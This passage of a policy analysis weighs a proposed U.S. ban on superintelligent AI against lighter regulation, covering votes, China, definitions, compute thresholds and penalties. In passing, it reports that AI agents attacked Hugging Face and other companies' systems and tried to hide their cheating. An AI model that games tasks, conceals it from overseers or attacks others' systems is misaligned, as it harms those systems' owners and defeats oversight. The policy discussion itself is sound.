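| Gebru and colleagues, in 2023 | Rules on present harms | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ng and LeCun, in 2023 | Free research, with rules on products | No | Unknown |
| Le Pogam | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Trump | Winning the race, without binding limits | No | No |

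### Would the two ends vote together?

Supporters of a ban would vote for the Sanders–Casar bill, and opponents of regulation would vote against it. Amodei and Trump would both want it to fail because they think it goes too far, although only Amodei wants a law.

A bill based on Amodei's principles might well face opposition from critics who don't agree on an alternative. Trump's allies would vote no, and supporters of a ban would have to decide whether slower development was better than the status quo. If no Republican voted for the bill, 42 no votes from the House's at least 259 Democrats might be enough to defeat it. But none of the ban's supporters in the table has said how they would vote. Casar said that laws are better than blog posts, which could mean that he would accept a weaker law, or only that he wanted his own.

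Sanders's record suggests that he might accept a weaker bill. In 2009 he offered an amendment to replace private health insurance with a single public scheme, withdrew it, and then voted for the Affordable Care Act, which did much less than he wanted. Congress could similarly vote first on an AI ban as an amendment. If it failed, its supporters could vote for the weaker bill after putting their preference on record. However, some of them might think that a law letting companies continue developing advanced AI could help to destroy humanity, a fear Sanders never had about the Affordable Care Act.

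The sponsor could lose more of these supporters by adding preemption, which could make a weak law worse for them than no law.

Party labels don't reliably show which end someone belongs to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have found common cause against data centres. Bannon also attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. Some Republicans may therefore vote for limits that their president opposes.

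### Foreign competition

Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept working at its present speed, a year-long American pause could use up the whole lead. One of Amodei's 90-day waits would use up at most a quarter to a half of it, and probably less, because people and older models could continue research during the wait.

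Casar replied that the United States should pursue international agreements as it did during the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on a ban abroad, and it also calls for export controls. These measures do not fully answer the objection, because the domestic pause would start before countries had reached an agreement. Starting the pause only when China agreed would satisfy some critics, but it would let China decide when American companies stop, and supporters of an immediate halt would object.

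How much this matters depends on the value of "winning". Suppose a legislator values both countries stopping at 5, America continuing alone at 3, both continuing at 2, and China continuing alone at 0. If China will stop with probability *s* whatever America does, then stopping is worth 5*s* to her and continuing is worth 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*). She should support the pause if *s* is above 50 per cent.

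Yudkowsky would choose different numbers. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, every outcome in which anyone continues is worth 0, and stopping is better for any *s* above zero. Trump seems to value winning above everything else. If America continuing alone is worth 6, America should continue even when China is certain to stop. Better information about China's plans could change the first legislator's vote, but not Yudkowsky's or Trump's.

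China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. But Amodei had proposed that democratic countries coordinate first and then negotiate with China. China might respond differently to an agreement that bound both sides from the start, such as the "enforceable, verifiable" deal that Steinhauser wants Trump and Xi to make.

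### What counts as superintelligence

"Most domains or tasks" is hard to measure. A court would need a list of tasks and have to decide whether the system must beat an average person or an expert. A model that beats most people at 60 per cent of the tasks on one list may beat them at only 40 per cent of those on another. In the United States, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, so a definition this loose would be risky in a statute with 20-year sentences.

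The precursor characteristics raise the opposite problem, because they may describe systems that already exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, and a prosecutor could call that deceiving humans. The ban would cover some current models if the characteristics were read strictly, but might cover very little if they were read loosely.

Sanders and Casar can reply that companies would not have to guess. During the pause, companies could check whether a planned training run exceeded 10^25 operations, and afterwards they would submit their plans to the department before starting. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the limit has the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047, because a small but dangerous model could fall outside the pause.

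If, as Westover and Sheffield argue, nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, then the bill's definition of superintelligence is as hard to apply as Amodei's safety thresholds. Their argument is a reason to prefer a simple limit on computation, though crude, to any rule that requires someone to assess what a model can do.

### Enforcement

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips working for 90 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, that costs about $14 million. The pause would therefore reach well beyond a few giant companies, and the government would have to watch many ordinary data centres. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be easier to police, since a run of that size takes about 32,000 chips for the same period, but it would let more models through. The government could also track sales of advanced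 chips, which only a few companies design.

The corporate death penalty may be too severe to be credible. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, and dissolving a company that size would hurt its shareholders and everyone who relies on its products. Officials might hesitate to do that over a training run slightly above the limit. The prison sentences are easier to adjust, because a judge can impose any term up to 20 years. Smaller fines, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would cover minor violations without weakening the ban, and nobody has given a reason to leave them out.

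Le Pogam's worry about officials with too much power also applies to the bill, which would give one department control over every advanced model. Amodei would at least require the government to follow a defined administrative process before it blocks a model. Sanders and Casar could add a right of appeal, but if appeals suspended the department's orders, a company could keep training until its appeal was decided.

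A ban gives officials less discretion than an approval system to favour one company over another. Le Pogam complained that regulating frontier laboratories would let rich incumbents write the rules and keep out rivals. Under a flat limit on computation, the incumbents would have to stop as well. This answers people who object mainly to favouritism, though it will not win over someone who wants to build advanced AI.

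### The cost of holding out

If a bill based on Amodei's principles fails, companies may not continue as they are. Anthropic could end its delay in January, and Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office complained in September that companies had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards but had done nothing meaningful. Anthropic has since acted, but a company that slows down alone has less reason to keep doing so if its rivals pull ahead.

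This makes the reversion outcome worse for people who want a ban, because the technology they fear may be built before the law passes. In the earlier calculation, a legislator who valued a weak law at 4 and a strong one at 10 needed about a 44 per cent chance of getting the strong one to justify holding out. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence while she waits, making a ban worthless, she needs about a 63 per cent chance.

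But this assumes the weak law is still worth 4. If she agrees with Yoon that Amodei's waiting periods would barely slow anything, she might value his plan at only 1, and a 16 per cent chance of the strong law would then justify holding out. Rapid progress is a good argument for accepting a weak law only if that law would reduce the danger in the meantime.

Rapid progress could also make a stronger law more likely. After AI agents attacked other companies' systems, California's governor revived the shutdown requirement he had vetoed. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited similar incidents in September when they urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. Another incident might help supporters of a ban more than a year of lobbying would, but if their fears are right, it might also do harm that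 no later law could repair.

For the same reason, people who want no binding limits cannot assume that the status quo will last. They benefit from each month without a federal law, but after a disaster Congress might pass something much closer to the Sanders–Casar bill than to Amodei's plan. Opponents of regulation who think such a disaster is likely have some reason to accept Amodei's plan now. Trump, who thinks America is ahead "by a lot" and should stay there, has given no sign that he accepts this argument.
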